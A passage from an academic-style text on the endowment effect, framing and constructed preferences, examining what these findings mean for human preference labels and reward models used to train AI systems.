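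Plott and Zeiler's participants had priced 14 lotteries for practice before they priced the mug. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the unpublished lottery data contained a large and persistent gap, which was awkward for Plott and Zeiler's argument. When they repeated the procedure, they again found no gap for mugs and a clear gap for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that they had used the lotteries only for training and that no training had come before them. They said that many of the lottery prices were irrational on any theory, and that buyers and sellers seemed to hold different beliefs about how the draws would turn out. They also conceded that their original abstract should have described the lotteries as training tools. In the published reply, *The Willingness to Pay--Willingness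 to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2011) maintain that all the mug data count against the endowment effect as a theory of preferences, and they link the lottery gaps to unstable attitudes towards uncertainty.

Isoni and colleagues offered two other explanations for why the mug gap vanished. Participants had been earning money in the practice rounds and may have spent it freely, which would raise buying prices. The emphasis on buying and selling, and where the experimenters placed the mug, may also have affected whether participants felt they were losing something. Plott and Zeiler replied that the first explanation does not fit other published results and that the second cannot rule out causes unrelated to loss. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler later used extensive training and practice rounds but failed to reproduce Plott and Zeiler's finding in *The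 willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (2015).

Knetsch's swap experiments drew the same criticism. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, accept that his discovery was important but attribute the reluctance to swap to features of the procedure. These disputes show that details of an experiment can enlarge or shrink the gap, sometimes to nothing, but they don't establish that misunderstanding is the whole cause. The mug gap could have disappeared under training because participants learned the rules, or equally because they stopped thinking of the mug as theirs.

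Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that the effect is real but that people can lose it. At a sports-memorabilia show in the early 2000s, the economist John List offered people swaps like Knetsch's. Experienced traders exchanged goods about as often as standard theory predicts, while newcomers mostly kept what they had received. We can't tell from this comparison alone whether trading removes the reluctance or whether people without it become traders. Tunçel and Hammitt's finding about repeated trials suggests that practice explains part of the difference. In a 2016 study that Chapman and colleagues summarise, people with trading experience asked less than others when selling consumer goods but offered about the same when buying them, so experience seems to affect selling prices. In *Experimental tests of the endowment effect and the Coase theorem*, a review named after the original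 mug paper, List (2020) finds that later evidence supports some of the original paper's conclusions and refutes others.

### Rival explanations

Standard economic theory allows for some gap, because buyers can pay no more than they have while sellers can ask for any sum. Suppose that a person's utility is the natural logarithm of their wealth m, plus a constant a if they have the good. A buyer will pay until the wealth given up cancels out a, and a seller needs enough extra wealth to replace a, which gives

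WTP = m(1 − e^(−a))

WTA = m(e^a − 1).

The ratio of WTA to WTP is therefore e^a. Someone with $40,000 who would pay $40 for a ticket would sell it for $40.04, so income effects are far too small to matter for mugs or concert tickets. If someone would pay half their wealth for something, the ratio would be 2.

The gap can be much larger when money cannot buy anything similar, as the economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991. If no amount of other consumption makes up for the loss of a wilderness, a person's WTA has no upper limit, but their WTP is still limited by their income. This fits the high ratios for environmental goods, but not the gap for a mug that the campus bookstore sells for $6. Hanemann's explanation also implies that sellers and choosers should name the same price, because they have the same wealth and options, but their prices differed in the mug experiments.

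Loss aversion explains the difference between sellers and choosers, and the absence of a gap for tokens, which people hold only to exchange. It fits the evidence less well if the reference point is what a person expected. In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) gave participants different probabilities of owning a mug and a pen, but otherwise treated the two items identically. If expectations set the reference point, people should have preferred the item they had expected to get. Heffetz and List found no sign that expectations alone could reproduce any of Knetsch's effect. Something else about receiving the mug must contribute, such as holding it or thinking of it as one's own.

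Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick proposed a different explanation in 2012, that the gap comes from people's dislike of bad deals. In their account, each person has a single value for an object but also keeps a reference price in mind, such as what it costs in a shop. Suppose the ticket is worth $40 to the user and similar tickets sell for $80. The user would pay up to $40 to buy the ticket, but if they owned it they would refuse anything below $80, because a lower price would feel like being cheated. If Weaver and Frederick are right, the gap should close if the market price falls to $40.

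The mug experiments offer a rough check on whether a reference price explains the gap. In one of them, students traded cardboard-framed binoculars that the bookstore sold for $4. The median owner asked for between $1.25 and $1.75, and the median buyer offered $0.75. Owners were willing to sell for well below the shop price, so if a reference price explains their behaviour, it must have been lower, perhaps a guess at what a classmate would pay.

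Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, attributes the gap to the order in which people think of reasons. People pricing an object consider reasons for and against having it. The side they consider first yields more reasons and makes those on the other side harder to recall. Sellers and buyers both tended to think of favourable reasons first, but the tendency was stronger in sellers. On a scale from −1 (every unfavourable reason came first) to 1 (every favourable reason came first), sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap shrank or vanished.

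Chapman and colleagues cite a related finding that buyers of basketball tickets thought mainly about the costs of attending the game, while sellers thought mainly about the benefits. If the user's price for the concert depends on which thoughts come up first, it is a constructed preference in Slovic's sense, and an assistant could change the price by asking a different question beforehand.

The last of the main explanations is caution. In Cautious Utility, a theory Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva published in 2024, people may be unsure how to trade one good against another, so they judge each option by the least favourable valuation they consider reasonable. In Chapman and colleagues' example, someone thinks an object might be worth $2 or $5 to them. They ask for $5 as a seller, in case they are giving up something valuable, and offer $2 as a buyer, in case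 they are overpaying. Their choice price is also $2, because a cautious chooser values the object at its lowest and knows exactly what the cash is worth. This fits the first set of mug prices, where choosers and buyers were close together, better than the second.

The caution explanation also predicts a wide gap for clean air or a small risk of death, which people rarely price, and a narrow gap for goods they trade often. The meta-analyses found roughly this pattern, though Hanemann's argument about substitutes also explains much of it.

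| Explanation | Choice price | When the gap should shrink | Link with loss aversion in gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and substitution | Same as WTA | The good is cheap or easy to replace | None |
| Loss aversion | Below WTA, and equal to WTP if spending money is not felt as a loss | The owner holds the good for resale | Strong and positive |
| Reference prices | The good's value to the person | The market price is close to that value | None |
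| Query theory | Depends on which reasons choosing brings to mind | Sellers think first about reasons to sell | None |
| Caution | Same as WTP | People know what the good is worth to them | Possible but not required |

Several of these causes could operate at once, and few experiments test more than two of them against each other. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, keeps loss aversion but lets λ vary with the range of outcomes at stake. Charles-Cadogan argues that a fixed λ cannot make the gap fade as the scale of a transaction changes, so λ must itself move towards 1. A variable λ could accommodate the smaller gaps in familiar markets, but an observer could then no longer measure a user's λ in one transaction and apply it to the next.

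### Whether loss-averse people show larger gaps

The last column of the table can be tested. If the same λ makes people turn down gambles and hold on to what they own, the people most averse to losses in gambles should have the widest gaps between selling and buying prices. Chapman and colleagues tested this between 2015 and 2020 in surveys with real payments, using 4,000 American adults chosen to represent the population. They surveyed 1,465 of the participants again about six months after the first survey.

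Each participant priced two lottery tickets, both as a seller and as a buyer. One ticket gave an even chance of 10,000 points (about $10) or nothing. As sellers, participants started with the ticket and chose whether to keep it or sell it at each price on a list. As buyers, they started with 10,000 points and could exchange some of them for the ticket. One set of questions came near the start of the survey and the other near the end, in random order. Chapman and colleagues used lotteries rather than mugs to give loss aversion the best chance of explaining the gap between the two prices, since a person might have one λ for money and another for mugs.

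As usual, people asked for more when selling a ticket (90% of its average payout) than they offered when buying one (68%). But only 58% of participants had a higher selling price than buying price. Another 12% gave equal prices, and 30% offered more than they would accept. Some of these 30% may have had no real gap, because the price lists were coarse. But the pattern was not simply carelessness, because a participant who offered more than they would accept for one ticket had a 65% chance of doing the same for the other.

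The researchers measured loss aversion in three ways. The first method estimated λ from ten choices between gambles and certain sums, each selected based on earlier answers. The second found the certain amount that a person considered as good as an even chance of winning or losing the same sum. The third fixed a possible gain and found the loss at which the person was indifferent between taking the gamble and doing nothing. Under the first and third methods, the correlation between loss aversion and the size of the gap was between −0.07 and 0.07. Under the second, it was about −0.4, or between −0.1 and −0.2 after adjusting for attitudes to risk, whereas loss aversion predicts a positive correlation.

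Random errors in people's answers are unlikely to be hiding a positive correlation. Most measures came from two versions of the same question, and the two answers correlated at between 0.64 and 0.83. The researchers used each answer to correct for errors in the other, and separately removed people who had failed attention checks or hurried through the survey. Neither step revealed a consistent positive correlation. Among 150 combinations of subgroup and method, 6 gave a significant positive correlation and 20 a significant negative one. At the lenient threshold they used, chance would produce about seven of each.

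Selling and buying prices were also almost unrelated. After correction for error, the correlation between WTA and WTP was −0.11 overall and ranged from −0.02 to −0.15 across the individual surveys. This is hard to explain with λ and a taste for risk alone. Differences in λ push the two prices in opposite directions, while differences in the taste for risk push both the same way, so the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly to produce a correlation this close to zero.

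Each price did correlate strongly with another measure. People with high selling prices also named high sums when asked what certain amount would be as good as a lottery (correlations up to 0.66). People with high buying prices were more willing to take risks when asked how large a gamble's prize would have to be for them to give up a fixed sum (correlation 0.45). Neither relationship held for the other price. Chapman and colleagues favour an explanation from earlier researchers, that people treat whichever option stays fixed on a list of choices as something they already have. On this account, a question can put someone in an owner's position without mentioning ownership. Participants behave like sellers when the lottery is fixed and the sums vary, and like buyers when the money is fixed and the lottery varies.

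Other researchers have found the predicted link between loss aversion and the gap. Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva reported in 2019 that the two were correlated among students at Brown University. The students asked $4.59 to sell a lottery with an even chance of $10 and offered $3.76 to buy it, according to Dean's 2022 lecture slides, *Reference Point Effects*. Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann found a significant positive correlation in 2022 for a physical object in a German non-student sample.

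Students may be a special case. Chapman and colleagues found hints of a positive link between the gap and loss aversion among participants who scored in the top 5% on a short intelligence test, and in two samples of University of Pittsburgh students, though only with one of the three measures of loss aversion. WTA and WTP were also positively correlated in both groups, at 0.32 for the high scorers and 0.16 for the students. These groups are small (only 47 high scorers answered the relevant questions about loss), but finding the same pattern in both makes it more believable. Perhaps people who reason carefully about gambles apply the same principles to selling.

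The German result is harder to dismiss in this way, and it may suggest that physical goods behave differently from lotteries. But Dietmar Fehr and Dorothea Kübler studied a representative sample of Germans in 2022, using a swap to detect the endowment effect, and found it unrelated to two measures of loss aversion. Their gambles were hypothetical, so the comparison is less exact. On balance, the evidence favours Chapman and colleagues for the general population, though the link between the endowment effect and loss aversion holds in some groups.

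### From a selling price to a buying price

An assistant can't reliably correct for the endowment effect by dividing every selling price by a fixed ratio, such as 2 or the latest meta-analysis's estimate, if buying and selling prices are almost uncorrelated across users. Suppose one user would sell a lottery ticket for $8 and another would sell the same ticket for $4. Dividing by 2 gives buying prices of $4 and $2. But if the correlation is −0.11, selling prices explain only about 1% of the variation in buying prices. The best prediction is then nearly the same buying price for both users, and slightly less for the one who asked for $8.

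A learner should be able to predict buying prices from selling prices somewhat better for concert tickets than for lottery tickets. A lottery ticket offers everyone the same chances, but a devoted fan will both ask more and pay more for a concert than someone who has never heard of the band. These differences in taste should create a positive correlation between the two prices that lotteries lack. To estimate a buying price, the learner would still have to divide the selling price by a number that depends on the person. That number would be below 1 for those who offer more than they would accept, close to 1 for an experienced trader, and probably above 2 for many other people.

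A developer could estimate the average ratio of selling to buying prices in a population and use it to predict total sales reasonably well. But the assistant in the ticket case has only one user, whose $80 asking price may reflect loss aversion, a glance at what similar tickets cost, or uncertainty about how good the concert will be. Each explanation implies a different amount that the user would pay for the ticket, so the assistant cannot infer that amount from the $80 alone.

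## Framing effects and judgments formed during questioning

Rewording a question can reverse what most people choose, and so can asking them to name a price instead of choosing. Owning a ticket might give someone a reason to value it differently, but new wording does not. Both kinds of reversal support Slovic's view that people often construct a preference while answering. The ratings that developers use to train AI systems contain many contradictions that fit this view, although some have simpler explanations.

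### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme, although saving 200 of the 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first group's choices would score the certain programme 0.9 points above the gamble, while one fitted to the second group's choices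 would score it 1.3 points below.

Prospect theory explains the reversal by a shift in the reference point. Describing outcomes as people saved suggests a starting point of 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while describing them as people dying suggests a starting point of no deaths, so every death is a loss. With the usual exponent of 0.88, saving 200 people has a value of about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of about 93, so the certain programme is preferred. When the outcomes are losses, 400 certain deaths have a value of about −195λ and the gamble about −186λ, where λ is the degree of loss aversion, so the gamble is preferred. Because λ multiplies both values, it doesn't affect which option is preferred, and someone with no loss aversion could still reverse their answer. A developer who had measured a user's λ would therefore not know how easily wording could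 sway that user.

The two descriptions may not mean the same thing to everyone. David Mandel reported in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which implies that the certain programme could save more than that, and that the framing effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200". Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin later found that the effect persisted despite such clarifications. A large replication project in 2014 also found the effect across 36 samples, at roughly half its original size. Most of the evidence therefore supports a real framing effect, but the dispute shows how hard it is to write two descriptions that differ only in wording, even when they include numbers.

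### Choosing, pricing and matching

People can also contradict themselves when the description stays the same and only the task changes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). In one pair of bets, the first gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Students chose between the bets in several such pairs, and later named a selling price for each bet on its own. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, so random mistakes can't be the cause.

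The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the reversals came from weak incentives or confusion, and in 1979 they ran their own experiments to discredit the result. The reversals persisted when students played for real money. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino also showed them.

The usual explanation is that the two tasks draw attention to different features of the bets. A price is a sum of money, so people asked to name one start from the largest prize, $16, and don't adjust down far enough. People asked to choose pay more attention to the chance of winning, which favours the safer bet.

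Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a similar pattern in 1988 without any gambling. Participants considered two road safety programmes, one that cost $55 million a year and left 500 deaths, and one that cost $12 million and left 570. When asked to choose, 67% preferred the programme with fewer deaths. Other participants saw the same figures with the $55 million missing, and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% named a sum above $55 million. The more expensive programme spends an extra $43 million to save 70 lives, or about $614,000 per life. A policymaker would therefore infer that most people value a life at more than $614,000 from the choices, but at less than that from the costs participants filled in.

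Slovic generalises from results like these to the thesis that people construct their preferences when asked about them. People can reach an answer in several ways, such as adjusting from a starting number or choosing the option that is best on the most important feature. The question influences which method they use, and therefore their answer. The thesis is most plausible for unfamiliar choices that require trading one kind of good against another, and much less plausible for habitual choices, such as ordering the same coffee every morning.

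Plott proposed a rival view, that people have underlying preferences and discover them through practice and feedback, so their early answers are errors that experience will correct. The behaviour of the experienced traders at the sports-memorabilia show fits this view fairly well. But annotators rarely get the feedback that discovery requires. An annotator who prefers one piece of medical advice to another never has to follow it, and will probably never learn whether the other would have helped more.

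### Coherent arbitrariness

Constructed preferences can look consistent, as Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003). They presented 55 business students with six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth $16. But nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the finer wine than for the ordinary one.

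In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise and said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents (one group) or 50 cents (the other). They then named the payment they would require for noises of different lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups consistently asked for more money for longer noises. An economist who saw only one group could have drawn a smooth supply curve and mistaken it for a stable preference.

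The size of the effect is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. But one clear case is enough to show that a person can consistently apply the same rule from one answer to the next even if the rule started from an arbitrary number.

Suppose the assistant asks its user whether they would sell the concert ticket for $150, and then asks for the lowest price they would accept. The user might say $95 for this seat, $130 for a better one and $60 for a worse one. If the assistant had started with $30, the prices might have been $50, $70 and $30. Both sets of prices rank the seats in the same order, so the assistant could use either to choose a seat for its user. The anchor matters when the assistant has to trade a seat for money. A $60 offer for the original seat is too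 low by the first set of prices but acceptable by the second.

The same distinction applies to AI feedback. Choosing the better of two responses resembles ranking seats, so an arbitrary starting level should do little harm. Deciding whether a request is too harmful to answer requires judging how harmful it is, and an anchor could shift all of a person's judgments of harm without changing how they rank requests. Repeating the question would not expose the problem if the anchor was the same each time.

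### Contradictory ratings in AI feedback

Most datasets of human comparisons can't show whether annotators contradict themselves, because the same person rarely judges the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two datasets of ratings that contain repeated or similar items. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number to guard against anchoring. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100.

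PRISM contains something like a preference reversal. Before the conversations, participants said how important qualities such as safety, creativity and factual accuracy were to them. Kirk and colleagues found that these statements were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular responses. This may be a failure of procedure invariance, but Kirk and colleagues point out that someone who cares about safety may have had no conversations where it came up.

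Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in how the same person rated similar prompts. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.91%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (35.66%).

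Both percentages depend heavily on which pairs the researchers included. In a robustness check at the same PRISM cut-off, they counted 43,933 similar pairs and found 54.9% of them inconsistent. Participants saw up to four responses to their opening message and can't have repeated prompts often enough to produce so many pairs, so the larger pool almost certainly includes different responses to a single message. Giving different responses different scores isn't a contradiction. Even in the main count, only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses.

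The figure for PluriHarms has a similar weakness. In four of the seven pairs of prompts behind it, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who had correctly scored the more harmful prompt higher, by more than 15 points. If these were not counted as inconsistent, the rate would be about 20%. A stricter count, which includes only differences above 30 points on equivalent prompts and differences above 15 points in the wrong direction on the others, gives 78 of 673, or 11.6%.

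#### The 44 repeated items

The PRISM analysis is more convincing where the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such pairs with scores at least 15 points apart, and the average difference was 35 points. They sorted the pairs by hand:

| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
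| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The reasoning behind the labels is sensible. Nobody is likely to have deep feelings about a greeting, but a neutral answer about Kanye West can seem either balanced or evasive, and a person might notice a different side of it each time. The researchers labeled all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 about subjective questions, contested values or creative tasks. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because they classified each contradiction partly by the content of the exchange. They also examined only pairs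 with large differences, so the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves.

Another problem is that some of these pairs may not come from separate occasions. After the opening message of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model side by side, and short replies from one model can easily be identical. One of the 44 pairs is a reply to a user's thanks that mentions tips on investing money, which is unlikely to have recurred word for word in another conversation. Kirk and colleagues also found a spike of scores at exactly 50, which they attributed to participants not moving the slider. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50. Someone who saw two identical replies, rated one and left the other slider alone would have produced such a pair. This may be a default effect or a way of saving effort,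 but we learn little from it about whether the person had an opinion.

#### Equivalent requests in different words

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used the three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent.

| Subject of the two requests | Mean harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
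| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 70.8% of people's ratings differed by 15 points or less, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% by more than 30 points. One person scored one of the two reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

These differences are large, but only the reactor pair looks like the disease problem, where one wording shifts most people's answers in the same direction. The two software requests had nearly the same average, so increases and decreases in individual ratings roughly cancelled out. A reward model can average out such contradictions. We also don't know how much of the variation comes from wording, because nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, and some people would presumably give the same request different scores on a 100-point scale.

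The reactor requests may also differ in substance. One is for a way to raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, and the other is for a plan to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Li and colleagues created their prompts by having a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from benign to unambiguously harmful, and their final set could include two versions of the same request. Prompts with very similar embeddings may therefore be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm, and the higher rating for one of them could be correct.

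Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts. Only one pair showed a statistically significant shift. They report an average shift of 17.7 points, and also that about 13% of participants, which would be two people, moved by 15 points or more. These figures seem hard to reconcile unless those two people moved by almost the whole scale.

#### Verdicts that change after filtering

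The most striking claim in the study is that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It rests on a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and theme they then calculated

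inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on one theme more alike than prompts in general. Most people's average ratio was below 1. People whose average ratio was below the median rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. If the ratio measures unreliability, unreliable annotators are also more permissive, and pooling everyone's ratings makes the judgments too lenient.

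But the ratio doesn't directly measure contradiction. A theme can contain both mild and severe requests, so an annotator who tells them apart will have more variance within the theme than one who marks everything to do with children as very harmful. The correlation may arise because some annotators judge by the topic and others by the details. That difference would still matter to a developer, but it would give no reason to prefer the stricter group.

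The researchers next simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of the less consistent half on 11. The published 18.6% matches the sum of the two, but filtering out the less consistent half changed only the 17 verdicts, or about 11%. The benchmark contains many borderline requests by design, so a small shift in the average can push many of them across the threshold.

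Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would improve one. Their study provides good evidence that individual ratings are often unreliable, but much weaker evidence that wording biases ratings in a consistent direction, which is an error that more data would not correct.

### What annotators believe and feel

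An annotator's beliefs about the AI system can shift labels even when the items being labeled stay the same. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, the car drove faster in one video and more cautiously in the other, and legally in both. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing. After attention checks, the researchers compared 46 people in each group, using only answers given with extreme confidence.

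People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched nothing. The result is therefore only suggestive, and it comes from driving videos instead of text.

Calling this shift a bias requires further argument, because an annotator who has just seen the car crash has a reason to prefer caution. A fast manoeuvre that is a good idea for a skilled driver can be a bad one for a clumsy driver. The harm comes from false beliefs about the driver's skill. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent that made no random moves earned an average return of 7.92 when the labels were based on the assumption that it had perfect control, but only 3.47 when they were based on the assumption that it acted at random half the time. A reward model that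 receives only the label can't distinguish an annotator's dislike of speed from distrust of the driver.

Mood and fatigue could have a similar influence, but there is less evidence for it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful working conditions change what annotators reward, perhaps towards responses that offer quick emotional comfort. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data of their own. Their reasoning about aggregation is sound. Suppose rested annotators choose a soothing response over a plain one half the time and stressed annotators choose it 70% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the soothing response wins 60% of comparisons and scores 0.4 points higher, however many labels the developer collects.

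Annotators may be unable to report such influences. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they gave reasons to do with the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. In related experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap a person's answer for its opposite and ask the person to explain it. When the answers concern moral or political attitudes, people notice only a third to a half of the swaps as they happen, and often defend the position they had rejected. An annotator's written explanation is therefore poor evidence that a preference existed before the question.

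### Questions about the best and the worst

Trained reward models also respond unevenly to positive and negative questions. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten publicly available reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to a question. When the question asked for the best thing ever, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing ever, the models on average distinguished more sharply among negative words, but only five of the ten showed this pattern.

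Christian and colleagues compare this with a framing effect in people. Suppose one holiday has outstanding attractions and serious drawbacks, while another is ordinary in every way. People asked which they prefer tend to pick the first, and so do people asked which they would cancel, because people focus on merits when choosing and on faults when cancelling. Developers nearly always ask annotators which response is better, so reward models may learn to distinguish good responses from excellent ones more finely than bad responses from dangerous ones.

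This is a plausible risk, but the experiment doesn't show that it comes from annotators. "Best" and "worst" are different questions, and a model's scores for one need not be the reverse of its scores for the other, since many words are bad answers to both. The reward models also seem to inherit tendencies from the language models they were built on. For example, they tend to give common words higher scores, even on the question about the worst thing. The asymmetry could therefore come from ordinary text, without any framing effect in the people who supplied the preferences.

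### Ownership and the status quo in annotation

No published study appears to have tested directly whether ownership or the status quo changes the labels that train reward models. Research on cognitive bias in RLHF tends to introduce the bias artificially. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, built training sets in which the biased answer beat the correct one three times out of four, then tested a way of giving suspect labels less weight. Such work can show how biased labels would affect a model, but not how many real labels are biased or in which direction. The unmoved sliders in PRISM come closest to evidence of a default effect, but the study did not randomise their starting position.

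The laboratory evidence on the endowment effect applies poorly to the standard comparison task. An annotator who compares two new responses owns neither and gives up nothing by rejecting one. Both options are gains for them, as they were for the choosers in the mug experiments, so loss aversion should not favour either response. We also can't use a price ratio from those experiments to predict how many points an owner would add on a rating scale.

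The evidence applies better to tasks that have a natural starting point. An annotator may compare an edited essay with the user's own draft, or a new version of a chatbot with the one they use every day. In a long conversation, they may judge later replies against an earlier one. In each case, a change can seem like a loss of something familiar. A simple, direct test would be to show two groups the same pair of drafts, tell each group that a different draft is the user's current text, and compare their preferences. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to expect a status quo effect in these tasks, but its size is unknown.

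The ticket case raises a different difficulty because the annotator isn't the owner. Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and George Loewenstein found in 2000 that people who don't own an object underestimate how much its owners will ask for it. Suppose a developer shows annotators a record of an assistant selling its user's ticket for $60 and asks whether the assistant acted well. Many of the annotators may approve of a sale that the user would have refused.

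## Why choices alone cannot separate values from reference effects

A developer who questioned only the assistant's own users, instead of annotators who don't own the ticket, could gather as many first-hand answers as needed and still not learn whether a user should sell. This is because a user who is right to keep the ticket can make exactly the same choices as one who is wrong to keep it.

### How the mix of questions sets the reward

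Take the prices from the loss aversion example, in which an owner would sell for $80 and a non-owner finds the ticket as good as $40. Real answers vary a little, so suppose the chance of preferring the ticket to $60 is

P(ticket) = σ((price − 60) / 10), where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model.

The 10 is a noise scale of $10, which sets how far an offer must be from someone's price before their answers become reliable. Owners keep the ticket with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and choosers take it with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. If the developer pools the answers to both questions, the fitted model gives these results:

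| Share of answers from owners | Ticket preferred | Fitted reward difference | Implied value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | +2.00 | $80 |
| 70% | 65% | +0.63 | $66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $60 |
| 30% | 35% | −0.63 | $54 |
| 0% | 12% | −2.00 | $40 |

The assistant learns to keep the ticket when 70% of the questions are owner questions and to sell it when 30% are, although the users are the same. Going from 10,000 answers to a million cuts the standard error of the fitted difference from about 0.02 to about 0.002, but the estimate still settles on +0.63 or −0.63, depending on that percentage.

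The problem doesn't show up in the fit either, because a difference of 0.63 predicts that people will prefer the ticket 65% of the time, which is exactly how often they do in the pooled answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) calls this kind of influence "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data. The proposed remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of one score. In tests on chatbots, this revealed hidden context and made the chatbots harder to trick into breaking their safety rules. A wide range of scores for the ticket would alert the developer that something was missing, but the developer would still have to decide which end of the range to act on.

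Mixed frames can produce a visible inconsistency in the choices when there are three or more options. Suppose a developer asks ticket owners whether they would swap for a restaurant voucher, voucher owners whether they would swap for a book, and book owners whether they would swap for a ticket. If two thirds of each group keep what they have, the ticket beats the voucher, the voucher beats the book and the book beats the ticket. No set of scores can fit all three results, and the best fit under the Bradley-Terry model gives the three items equal scores.

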